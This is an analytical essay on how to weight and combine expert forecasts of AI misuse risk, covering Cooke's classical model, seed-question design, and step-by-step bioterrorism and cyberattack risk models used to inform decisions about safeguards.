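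Cooke takes this as a reason not to judge experts by adding up their scores on single questions. But this forecaster is still useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The objection is stronger when someone calculates with the probabilities themselves. An official who multiplies a 45% chance of a flood by its cost will overspend if floods never follow such forecasts. Decisions about safeguards often involve this calculation, so calibration matters more for them than for picking winners.

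### Whether the weights work on new questions

A method that favours the people who did best on a set of questions will look good on those same questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions used to set the weights in 53 of the 58 studies from 2006 to 2021 that Cooke lists. To test performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

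Cooke checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but replied that the test is biased. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the model has to predict that question. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates this with two people who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weights and the pooled forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first person gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%. The model then scores worse on the removed tail because it gave tails a lower probability.

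This criticism of Clemen's test is fair, but it also shows a weakness in the model, because weights that depend so heavily on one question are unreliable. In a study of how material spreads through the atmosphere, one expert had 77% of the weight. Leaving out one of the 23 seed questions could cut that to 41% or raise it to 100%.

In his own test, Cooke split the seeds in half, set the weights on one half and scored them on the other, then swapped the halves. He did this for 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Luck alone would produce that about once in 800 tries, although the comparisons aren't fully independent because the two from each study used the same experts.

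The later evidence is stronger. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested 33 newer studies. They set the weights on about 80% of each study's seed questions, scored them on the rest, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies, and their score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later added 16 studies to those 33. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of the 49, and the typical ratio was 1.63. Unless some of the earlier results changed, performance weights scored higher in all 16 added studies.

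A ratio of 1.63 compares calibration multiplied by information, so it does not mean that the forecasts were 63% closer to the truth. The whole gain came from information. On the held-out questions, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5.) Performance weighting therefore gave narrower ranges but slightly worse calibration. That is usually worthwhile for an engineer, but less clearly so for an official who most fears missing a danger, because the narrower range may leave out a possibility that only a low-weighted expert took seriously.

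Performance weighting improves single best estimates less. Across the 49 studies, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a typical error 1.65 times that of performance weighting. But that error was also 1.46 times the error from averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights, so the weights themselves account for a factor of only about 1.13. Even that factor overstates the benefit of the weights, because it was measured on the same questions used to set them. In the salmonella example, the average of the middle estimates was 533, while the pooled distributions had medians close to the true value of 200 with or without performance weights. An organiser with no time to write seed questions can still get most of the benefit by asking experts for ranges.

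### Whether some experts really are better

Performance weighting makes sense only if high scores reflect something lasting about the expert. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, which created imaginary experts whose scores could differ only by chance. They did this 1,000 times for each of 49 studies. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the reshuffled panels' averages in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if real experts also differed only by chance.

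Some experts do perform better than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts and found that performance varied more between questions than between experts. They also found that weights from a rival scoring rule were competitive with Cooke's, which suggests that an organiser need not use his formula.

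Most experts in the 33 studies did badly by Cooke's standard, with only 87 of 320 having calibration scores above 0.05. Experts also can't reliably tell which of their colleagues perform well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. This counts against deferring to a panel's most eminent virologist or security official, at least when the answer has to be a probability.

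Ten seed questions, the usual number, can identify only large differences in calibration. Cooke calculated that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time would outscore a perfectly calibrated expert 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten. With 20 seeds, results in the proportions 4, 6, 6 and 4 give a calibration score of 0.006, but the same proportions with ten seeds give 0.10, which is above the usual cutoff.

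Four of the panels dealt with subjects close to misuse. Twelve experts estimated how people would respond to different doses of bioterror agents, and performance weights scored about twice as well as equal weights on held-out questions. On a panel about terrorism, performance weights scored 1.33 times as well as equal weights when 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights, but only 1.01 times as well when averaged over all training-set sizes. On a panel about political violence, equal weights scored about twice as well as performance weights even on the questions used to set the weights, a test that favours performance weighting. On a panel about geopolitics, performance weights scored much better than equal weights on that same easier test. Four panels are too few to establish a pattern, but the clearest success on held-out questions was about biology, not about what people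 would choose to do.

Cooke, who invented the model, and his collaborators ran most of the favourable tests, and they have an interest in its success. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40. They used Clemen's method of removing one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke found large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and the original ones. The overall record still favours performance weighting, but an independent test would be more convincing than another by Cooke.

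### The nearest test on AI biorisk

No published study appears to use Cooke's model to estimate AI uplift. The closest is a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, made after its forecasters had predicted the results of the Active Site trial. The institute looked separately at how the 15 most accurate forecasters judged the wider danger. In effect, this weighted those 15 equally and gave everyone else, including all the virologists, a weight of zero.

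| Chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 | Before the trial results | After the trial results |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 15 most accurate | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Median of all forecasters | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Choosing the most accurate people therefore lowered the estimate by a factor of 1.7 before they knew the results and by a factor of two afterwards. These changes are small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. On a logarithmic scale, the shift from 0.3% to 0.18% is only about a tenth of that gap.

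The shift could also be luck. If the institute had drawn 15 of the 77 forecasters at random, their median would have fallen between roughly the 40th and 60th percentiles of the full sample about two thirds of the time. An estimate of 0.18% is probably within that range, since the 25th percentile was 0.005%. The institute also calls its top-20% cutoff arbitrary, although it tried others.

The accurate forecasters also disagreed widely with one another. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 73-fold range. Two people can both correctly expect novices to struggle in a laboratory but have very different views on how many skilled people want to cause an epidemic, or how often laboratories have accidents. An official who knew which forecasters had predicted the trial correctly would still have to choose among their risk estimates.

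The result can also be reassuring. If the pooled estimate is about 0.2% or 0.3% whether or not the organiser selects for accuracy, a decision that makes sense at both figures doesn't depend on getting the weights right. The decision could still be wrong if accurate and inaccurate forecasters share an error.

### The transfer problem

Cooke's tests show that people who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on other seed questions from the same session. An official needs to know whether they also do well on the question that prompted the study, which hardly anyone has checked. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later learned the answers to the real questions in only two of the model's first 45 studies and in none of the next 33. These answers are rare because people consult experts about things they can't measure. Seed performance is an especially uncertain guide when the seeds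 are about next year's test scores and the real question is about a catastrophe.

In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Weighting participants by that accuracy would therefore have changed the group's estimate of long-run risk very little.

Short-run skill could still help with long-run questions despite that result. Accurate forecasters might be better at judging catastrophes on average, but still disagree because they have too little evidence to work with. It's also possible that their skill doesn't carry over at all. The tournament can't show which explanation is right, because nobody will know the long-run answers for decades.

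The choice of seed questions can also determine which experts get the most weight. Questions about AI benchmarks would have favoured the tournament's AI experts over its superforecasters, while questions about novices in the Active Site trial would have favoured superforecasters over virologists. Both sets are relevant to uplift, so an organiser who already knew these results could choose whichever set gave more weight to the experts they agreed with. Organisers should publish the seed questions, or at least the rules for choosing them, before anyone knows how the experts will score.

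### Why rare events can't grade experts

Scoring people on biological attacks themselves would avoid the transfer problem, but large attacks are far too rare. Suppose one forecaster gives such an attack a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 1%. Ten years without an attack favour the first by only 0.999¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰, or 1.09 to 1. The number of quiet years needed to favour that forecaster by 10 to 1 is:

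ln(10) / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 254

A single attack would immediately favour the second, more worried forecaster by 10 to 1, but it would also be the disaster that the forecast was supposed to help prevent. Equally strong evidence for the more reassuring forecaster would take about 250 years without an attack.

An organiser could speed this up by asking about many unrelated rare events. If the two forecasters differed tenfold on 50 such events every year, and none of the events happened, the evidence would reach 10 to 1 in about five years. This would be a good way to find people who habitually exaggerate or dismiss small risks, but a much weaker way to find people who understand biological weapons.

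### Seed questions for misuse risk

Good seed questions for misuse would resolve within a year or two and resemble the parts of an uplift estimate that experts disagree about. Most of the available seed questions bear on the first two of the five component questions: whether a model gives correct advice and whether the user can carry it out.

| Seed question | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
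|---|---|---|
| When will a model reach a given score on a biology or hacking benchmark? | Correct advice | Users, attempts, defences, harm |
| What share of novices will complete each step of a laboratory trial? | Correct advice, users' ability | Attempts, defences, harm |
| What share of beginners using AI will break into a defended test network? | Correct advice, users' ability, some defences | Attempts, harm |
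| What share of suspicious test orders will DNA suppliers stop? | One defence | Everything else |
| How many AI-assisted attacks will a public database list next year? | A mixture of attempts, defences and reporting | AI's contribution, harm |

Laboratory trials are the best of these for biological uplift, because they measure what people can do with a model's help. To use the institute's forecasts of repeat trials in Cooke's model, an organiser would need 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles from each forecaster, and more than one trial. Cooke's calibration score treats the seed questions as independent, but the steps of a trial are not. Suppose an expert gives ranges for 20 steps and novices do slightly worse than expected, so that every true value falls within the expert's range but below the median. The four bins then hold 0, 20, 0 and 0 answers, and the calibration score is about one in two million.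 That score would reveal a serious bias if the 20 questions were unrelated, but in one trial it could come from a single surprise, such as an unusually weak group of novices.

Questions about when AI models will reach particular benchmark scores are easier to obtain and more plentiful. They would test who understands the pace of AI progress, which matters because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. But employees of AI companies may have seen the scores of unreleased models, in which case their answers wouldn't measure their judgement. An expert who earned a high weight by predicting benchmarks also shouldn't automatically keep it when the panel estimates novices' success in a laboratory.

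A forecaster could correctly predict next year's count of AI hacking incidents just by knowing that journalists have become more interested in the subject, or that an AI company plans to disclose more cases, so incident counts are an unreliable measure of the number of attempts. Total cybercrime losses come closer to measuring harm, but don't separate out AI's contribution. Organisers could improve on both by asking forecasters to predict what share of a random sample of attacks investigators will classify as AI-assisted, using rules fixed in advance. The investigators would still miss some skilled use of AI.

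There is no good seed question for how many people would attempt a biological attack. Failed and abandoned attempts mostly stay secret, and too few become known to score experts' predictions. Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Seed questions about harm are a little easier to find, because forecasters could predict the size of natural outbreaks or how quickly health systems will detect them. But an attacker might choose a pathogen or a place that makes natural outbreaks a poor guide.

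An organiser who runs such a test should therefore apply the weights only to the parts of the estimate that resemble the seed questions. An expert who predicts several trials well has earned extra weight on how many novices will succeed with next year's models, but their record so far is no reason to give them extra weight on how many people want to attack.

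## Risk models that give each step to the relevant specialty

An expert may deserve extra weight on only one part of an uplift estimate, so some analysts split the estimate into steps before they ask anyone for a number. Under *deference by step*, experts in each specialty answer only those of the five component questions they know about, and the analyst multiplies the answers together. This method draws on what each expert knows, but it can produce a total that none of them believes.

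### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the steps

Suppose a laboratory expert expects one attempted biological attack a year and gives each attempt a 1% chance of success, while a threat analyst expects one attempt a decade and gives each a 10% chance. Both expect one successful attack a century, so a survey of only the total would miss their disagreement about how often attacks are attempted and how likely each is to succeed.

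| Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory expert: 1 | Laboratory expert: 1% | 0.01 |
| Threat analyst: 0.1 | Threat analyst: 10% | 0.01 |
| Threat analyst: 0.1 | Laboratory expert: 1% | 0.001 |
| Laboratory expert: 1 | Threat analyst: 10% | 0.1 |

Multiplying the experts' estimates for the steps in their own fields gives 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 that each of them estimates overall. Using their estimates for the steps in each other's fields instead gives 0.1, ten times their overall estimate. The experts disagree tenfold about both steps, so their agreement on the total is weak evidence that 0.01 is right.

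The figure an official should use depends on how the experts reached their estimates. If each knows their own subject and guessed at the other's, 0.001 is the best choice. Specialists may overlook obstacles outside their own field, so each could easily overestimate the probability of the step they don't study.

But the two experts may be describing the same world in different terms. Suppose one person a year attempts an attack, and nine in ten of those who try are amateurs with no chance of succeeding, while the tenth is capable and has a 10% chance. The laboratory expert counts everyone who tries, and so estimates one attempt a year with a 1% success rate. The analyst counts only capable people, and so estimates 0.1 attempts a year with a 10% success rate. Both are right, and both estimates imply 0.01 successful attacks a year. Deferring to each expert on their own step would multiply the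 analyst's count of capable attackers by the success rate for all attackers, which counts the amateurs' incompetence twice. An organiser can avoid this by defining "attempt" before asking for estimates.

The experts may also have worked backwards. Both may have started from the historical record, which contains very few successful attacks, and then chosen a number for the step outside their specialty to fit that record. If so, the total has better support than either step, and an official who replaced it with 0.001 would be ignoring the historical evidence.

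Experts who agree about today's risk may also disagree widely about uplift. Suppose both experts accept that a new model would raise the success rate to 20%. The laboratory expert's total then rises from 0.01 to 0.2, a factor of 20, while the analyst's only doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. Their totals now differ tenfold, even though they agree about the risk without the model and the success rate with it.

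### A six-step model of bioterrorism

Righetti built a step-by-step model of one narrow threat. It covers an individual or a group of up to five people, with no organisation or state directing them, who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with enough money to try, grouped by education;
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
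3. the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police;
4. the share who would try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of work;
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti based most of the first factor on statistics about degrees and wealth, and most of the last on the record of natural pandemics. For laboratory success, he used published estimates and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, with error rates in other skilled work such as surgery as a rough check. For practical obstacles, he looked at terrorist plots of many kinds, plots against US presidents and 23 elaborate heists, only five of which failed. For motive, he compared past interest in biological weapons with mass shootings and suicides by airline pilots. His estimate of the chance of an epidemic relies heavily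 on private conversations with experts. He considers the evidence weakest on motive and on whether a released virus would spread.

Righetti then asked what would change if AI passed two tests. The first would require a trial showing that, with AI, the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus rose by ten percentage points. The second would require AI to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rated satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow where this scenario changes them. The last row is calculated from the rows above it and his estimate of a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

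| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

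The last row adds up to about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's headline figures of 0.15% and 1.0% differ slightly because he drew values at random from a range for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. His ranges for the results are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year with AI.

In this model, the most useful kind of expertise changes as AI improves. Without AI, people with biology doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk, so the estimate depends most on how often trained scientists want to carry out a biological attack. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for about 60% of the risk, and the estimate depends much more on what beginners can do in a laboratory.

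Even the laboratory step needs more than one specialty. The median respondent to the 2025 survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. But Righetti estimated, from studies of past plots and other evidence, that only 32% of attackers who put in a month would last three months, 16% would last six and 8% would last a year. Combining the two gives an overall success rate of about 1%, with more than half of the successes coming from people who persist for a year. A virologist can judge how the chance of success rises with practice, but a terrorism researcher is better placed to estimate how long an attacker would keep trying.

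An analyst who breaks a risk into steps still has to decide whom to believe at each one, as Righetti did when estimating motive. The survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million a year. He thought some of them were unreasonably high and gave more weight to historical comparisons.

His reviewers didn't divide the work by specialty either. All six specialists, including a terrorism scholar and a biochemist, and all five superforecasters estimated every factor. Their medians implied a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, fairly close to his own, but they had read his draft first and may have stayed near his numbers. Individual reviewers disagreed far more, and in several cases two people gave ranges for the same factor that didn't overlap. Righetti published the answers without names, so readers can't combine the terrorism scholar's estimate of motive with the biochemist's estimate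 of laboratory success to see how much the total changes.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks leave more data, which allows more detailed models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine, covering threats from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The models estimate the chance of success by breaking an attempt into a chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' objectives.

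The models link these factors to benchmark scores. Experts consider a particular test problem, imagine an AI system that can reliably solve it but nothing harder, and estimate each factor for attackers who have that system. When a better AI system appears, an analyst can then update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. Murray and colleagues based their "state of the art" on systems available in October 2025, which had solved 55% of the Cybench problems tried. The best score had reached 82% by the end of that year, so their results for AI that can solve nearly every benchmark problem soon became the more relevant ones.

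They collected the estimates with the IDEA protocol, a form of Delphi study whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then discuss one another's answers and reasons and revise their own in private, and the organisers combine the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The fourth number is meant to reduce overconfidence. In the cyber study, superforecasters led the discussion, so they could contribute their skill with probabilities without having to judge the hacking.

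Collecting the estimates took so much work that human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 sets of estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists to imitate.

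The human experts disagreed most about how many attackers there would be, how many attempts each would make and how much damage would follow. They disagreed much less about the chance of completing each technical step, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.67, whereas the number of attackers could grow tenfold.

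The experts' reasons suggest that arithmetic alone doesn't explain their disagreement. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs, while others replied that a newcomer's main problem is gaining the trust of established criminals, which AI can't supply. Some expected existing gangs to attack more often once AI had automated the technical work, while others thought they would hold back to avoid attention. Among the technical steps, the experts' answers varied widely on moving from the first hacked computer to others on the same network. They also disagreed strongly about getting the victim to pay, because nobody knew whether an AI that is good at code would also be good at negotiating. Experience of breaking into networks helps little with several of these questions.

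The simulated experts were least reliable on the same quantities, where their estimates were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Their probabilities for each step were within 6% of the human estimates on average. When all the steps were combined, the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplied the risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. In two scenarios the simulated experts reported that AI reduced the risk, partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original data and so cut off the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and these gaps are a good reason to follow that advice for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

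Murray and colleagues combined the answers by taking every factor in a simulation run from a single expert, who could differ from run to run. This is the opposite of deferring by step, and it keeps each expert's view intact. With the laboratory expert and the threat analyst, every run would give 0.01 successes a year. Averaging the two experts at each step would instead give 0.55 attempts a year with a 5.5% chance of success, or about 0.03 successes a year, three times what either expects. Taking the geometric mean at each step would give 0.01 again. So a pooling rule that seems harmless for one question can change the answer when an analyst applies it to each factor in a product.

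### Linked steps, missing steps and steps that nobody owns

Multiplying separate estimates is safe only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 could do the laboratory work, and 20% of all 1,000 could overcome the practical obstacles. Multiplying gives two people who could do both. But the ten who could do the laboratory work are unusually able and determined, so perhaps five of them could also overcome the obstacles.

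The usual remedy is to ask specialists about each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. Both the bioterrorism model and the cyber models use this approach, but it makes the questions harder to answer because a security specialist has to imagine the sort of person who succeeds at virology. One of Righetti's reviewers also complained that the laboratory and practical steps were "too intertwined" to separate.

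Ability and motive are also linked, because someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance of success is more likely to start than someone who expects a year and 1%. Righetti therefore doubled the share of graduates and less educated people who would try once AI made success more likely. Three reviewers doubted that the evidence could support this change. Without it, the AI scenario in the calculation above would fall from about 1.1% to 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase attributed to AI depends on a judgement about motives. The two factors also reinforce each other. In the model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

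Splitting an attack into many steps can also lead analysts to underestimate its chance of success, an error forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst who splits an attack into 20 steps and cautiously gives each a 50% chance will conclude that it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Few people would say "one in a million" if asked about the whole attack. The error arises partly because people hesitate to say 95% even when a step is nearly certain for anyone who has got that far. Righetti guarded against this by also asking reviewers for an overall estimate, which could differ from the product of their answers. Several reviewers gave a different figure, though for the group as a whole the product was close to the overall estimate. A large gap between the two would be a reason to look for a link or a route that the model has left out.

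Errors also grow as the chain lengthens, though not as fast as critics sometimes suggest. If each of six factors has a typical error of threefold, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the final estimate is about 15-fold. It would be 729-fold only if all six errors were in the same direction, which can happen when experts share a habit. For example, if six experts each double their figure to be safe, the final estimate will be 64 times too high.

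Even a small inconsistency in a model's inputs can matter. For novices' chance of overcoming practical obstacles, Righetti settles on 50% in his text but uses 26% in his detailed tables and 33% in his summary. Using 50% instead of 26% in the calculation above would raise the risk with AI from 1.1% to 2.0%, but the risk without AI only from 0.16% to 0.20%.

Leaving something out of a model can bias its total in either direction. If a model omits a barrier that stops nine attackers in ten, its total is ten times too high. The cyber models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, both of which raise their totals. Omitting a second route to the same harm makes the total too low. Righetti's model leaves out states and larger groups, so he regards its total as closer to a minimum for biological risk as a whole.

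More detail does not always help. Murray and colleagues point out in their account of the method that an expert who judges a broad step can allow for routes that nobody has listed, and that breaking the step into named parts loses that knowledge. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each imagine a different attack, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen.

Specialists seem able to catch bad numbers in their own field. Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to the three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test was small, had one reviewer, and covered only recognising wrong estimates, which is easier than supplying right ones.

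The Active Site trial shows how the harder task can go wrong. A model that used the virologists' median forecast of how many novices would succeed without AI would have started with a figure about 4.5 times too high, and the error would have carried through every later multiplication.

Some steps don't fall within any one specialty, and the most important of these is how a novice uses an AI system. Judging this step takes knowledge of both AI and the relevant danger, but Murray and colleagues report a shortage of people who have both, and even they may never have watched a novice at work. Until more trials provide data, an organiser could give this step to a mixed panel and weight each member's judgment by how well they predicted earlier trials.

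### When officials don't need to choose between experts

An official needs to settle a disagreement only if settling it would change a decision. Suppose, again for illustration, that a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the annual risk without the safeguard is p, it saves an expected p × ½ × $10 trillion a year, which exceeds its cost when p is above 0.02%.

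| Expert's estimate of annual risk | Expected saving a year | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | Yes |
| 0.005% | $250 million | No |

The experts who put the risk at 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold, but either estimate would justify buying the safeguard, so the official doesn't need to work out which of them is right. The 0.005% estimate would not justify it. But if the only two candidates are 0.005% and 0.1%, the safeguard is still worth buying unless the official is at least 84% confident in the lower figure, because a 16% chance that the risk is 0.1% brings the expected risk up to 0.02%.

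The experts can split differently over a safeguard with a different price. An equally effective safeguard that cost $200 million would be worth buying at any risk above 0.004%, so all three would support it. At $10 billion, it would be worth buying only at a risk above 0.2%, and the expert who put the risk at 0.1% would switch to opposing it. An official may therefore learn more by asking each expert which of several safeguards they would buy than by asking for a more precise risk estimate.

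The same test applies to the bioterrorism estimates. At $8.75 million per life, the value Righetti takes from a US government agency, the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI scenario are worth about $100 billion. A $1 billion safeguard would pay for itself by preventing 1% of them. The six specialists who reviewed his model expected only about 2,000 extra deaths, so the safeguard would have to prevent about 6% of those. Both percentages are small, so an official who believed that AI had reached the level in the scenario could justify the safeguard without deciding between Righetti and his reviewers. Only another laboratory trial would directly test whether AI has reached that level.

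Step-by-step models can also show where to spend money. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists finding an attack's bottleneck as one of their main uses, and people who disagree about the total risk may still agree on the bottleneck. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes further, proposing that developers and regulators define unacceptable misuse risk by expected harm, taking into account both what a model can do and how the company releases it.

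The terms of release affect the threshold because they affect how well a safeguard works. If attackers can download another model that is nearly as good and has no safeguards, the $1 billion measure might cut the chance of disaster by only 5% instead of half. The measure would then be worth its cost only if the annual risk exceeded 0.2%. The experts' estimates of 0.1% and 1% would now lead to different decisions, so the official would have to choose between them.
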